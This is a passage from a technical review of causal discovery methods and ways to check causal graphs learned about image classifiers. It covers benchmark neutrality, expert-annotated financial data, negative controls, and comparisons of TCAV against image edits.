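Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that no simulated benchmark can be neutral. They compared DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM, with FLOP, which can find only a set of equivalent graphs and orients the remaining arrows at random. FLOP did better on randomly generated graphs, even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, because the independences in these graphs left few arrows undetermined. DirectLiNGAM did better on simple chains, where the independences determine none of the arrows, because it can also use the non-Gaussian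 noise. They also found that one method of removing the variance clue weakened effects, which brings the data closer to violating the faithfulness assumption. But they cite evidence that variance order may be informative in some real data, so it may not always be an artefact.

*Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that relaxes the faithfulness assumption and recovers variables that are informative only jointly, such as suppressors. But the method also produced extra edges and wrongly excluded others, and some of its computations failed.

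Few real datasets have known causes. Averin and colleagues list a network of 11 proteins in which experimenters have intervened, and a set of laboratory devices whose variables a computer can control. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) uses an optical experiment with known settings to test methods for finding causal variables in raw measurements.

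Jonnalagedda and colleagues took the more common route of asking experts. Their data covered 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters, and annotators judged which of 71 types of corporate action directly affect which of 11 items in the accounts. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranks a direct pair above one that is not direct, comparing pairs that involve the same action:

| Method | Score (0.5 is chance) |
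|---|---|
| Causal discovery methods | 0.528 to 0.700 |
| Simple correlation between each pair over time | 0.824 |
| No company data, only how often experts called the item directly affected by other actions | 0.860 |

The discovery methods did poorly even though the researchers had used the experts' answers to choose the methods' settings. When the compared pairs shared an item in the accounts, simple correlation scored 0.643 and no discovery method scored above 0.579.

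The experts' answers are uncertain, since all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. The researchers also had to limit the algorithms that needed the most computation, and company accounts have extreme values that a table of bird attributes lacks. The study therefore provides limited evidence about image classifiers, but it shows that a sophisticated algorithm can do worse than correlation on real data.

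### Checks for a learned graph

The usual checks catch different errors, and most of them work only on the table:

| Source of the error | Resampling | A second algorithm | An invisible concept as a control | Editing new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | No | Sometimes | Often | Yes |
| Noisy annotation | No | Rarely | Often | Yes |
| Too little data | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
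| Arrow fixed in advance | No | Yes, if it learns the arrow from data | No | Only for arrows to the prediction |

**Resampling** would show that the association between angle and prediction is barely detectable, but it would not remove the false arrow from "smile" or any arrow from a template.

Checking a graph with **a second algorithm** is most useful when the two algorithms make different assumptions. If PC outputs smile → Ŷ and FCI outputs smile o→ Ŷ, PC's arrow depends on the assumption that there is no hidden common cause. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both algorithms use the same table, and a faulty column can cause errors in both.

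A **negative control** is a comparison in which a sound method should find nothing. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) compares each learned graph with a random graph that has the same number of edges, as Anne Helby Petersen called for in 2024. It then counts how often the random graph is at least as close to the truth. This gives a baseline for judging scores. For example, on GLANCE's hardest dataset, a random graph with eight arrows would score about 0.2 on average, if the index counts arrows to the image and the random graph always puts the image last.

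That comparison requires a known causal graph, which is not available for a real classifier. An auditor could instead add a concept that correlates with the class but is absent from the network's input. For the bird classifier, this could be the bird's song. Song depends on species, so it will correlate with the prediction, but a photograph does not record it. If FCI reports song as a possible cause about as often as wing shape, the result for wing shape is weak evidence that the network uses wing shape.

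**Editing new pictures.** The most direct check is to edit the concept in pictures that were not used to learn the graph. The auditor writes down in advance what the graph implies, edits the pictures and counts the predictions that change. If the graph has smile → Ŷ and none of 100 randomly chosen pictures changes class when the smile is edited, probably fewer than 3% of such pictures would change class. The arrow could still reflect small changes in the score, but it would not explain many decisions.

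Bjøru and colleagues compared TCAV's results with the effects of editing images. TCAV suggested that arched eyebrows strongly favoured the output "attractive", because a small step towards them raised the score for 98% of the men without them whom the network had classed as unattractive. But when the researchers edited arched eyebrows into pictures of young men in this group, only 0.3% of the predictions changed to "attractive", compared with 21% when they edited them out of pictures of young men who had them. The percentages need not match, because TCAV measures the effect of small steps and the edits measure changed decisions, but the direction of the effect also differs. The researchers suggest that correlated concepts may have distorted TCAV's result.

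The generator in this study represented age only as young or old, so it could make a person near the boundary look younger while editing something else. As a control for such side effects, an auditor can have the generator rebuild each picture with all its concepts unchanged. Any changes in the predictions after this sham edit show how much of the apparent effect comes from the generator.

Editing existing photographs can test an arrow from "smile" to the prediction, but not an arrow from gender to smiling. Testing the second arrow requires information about the people in the photographs and how their pictures entered the dataset.
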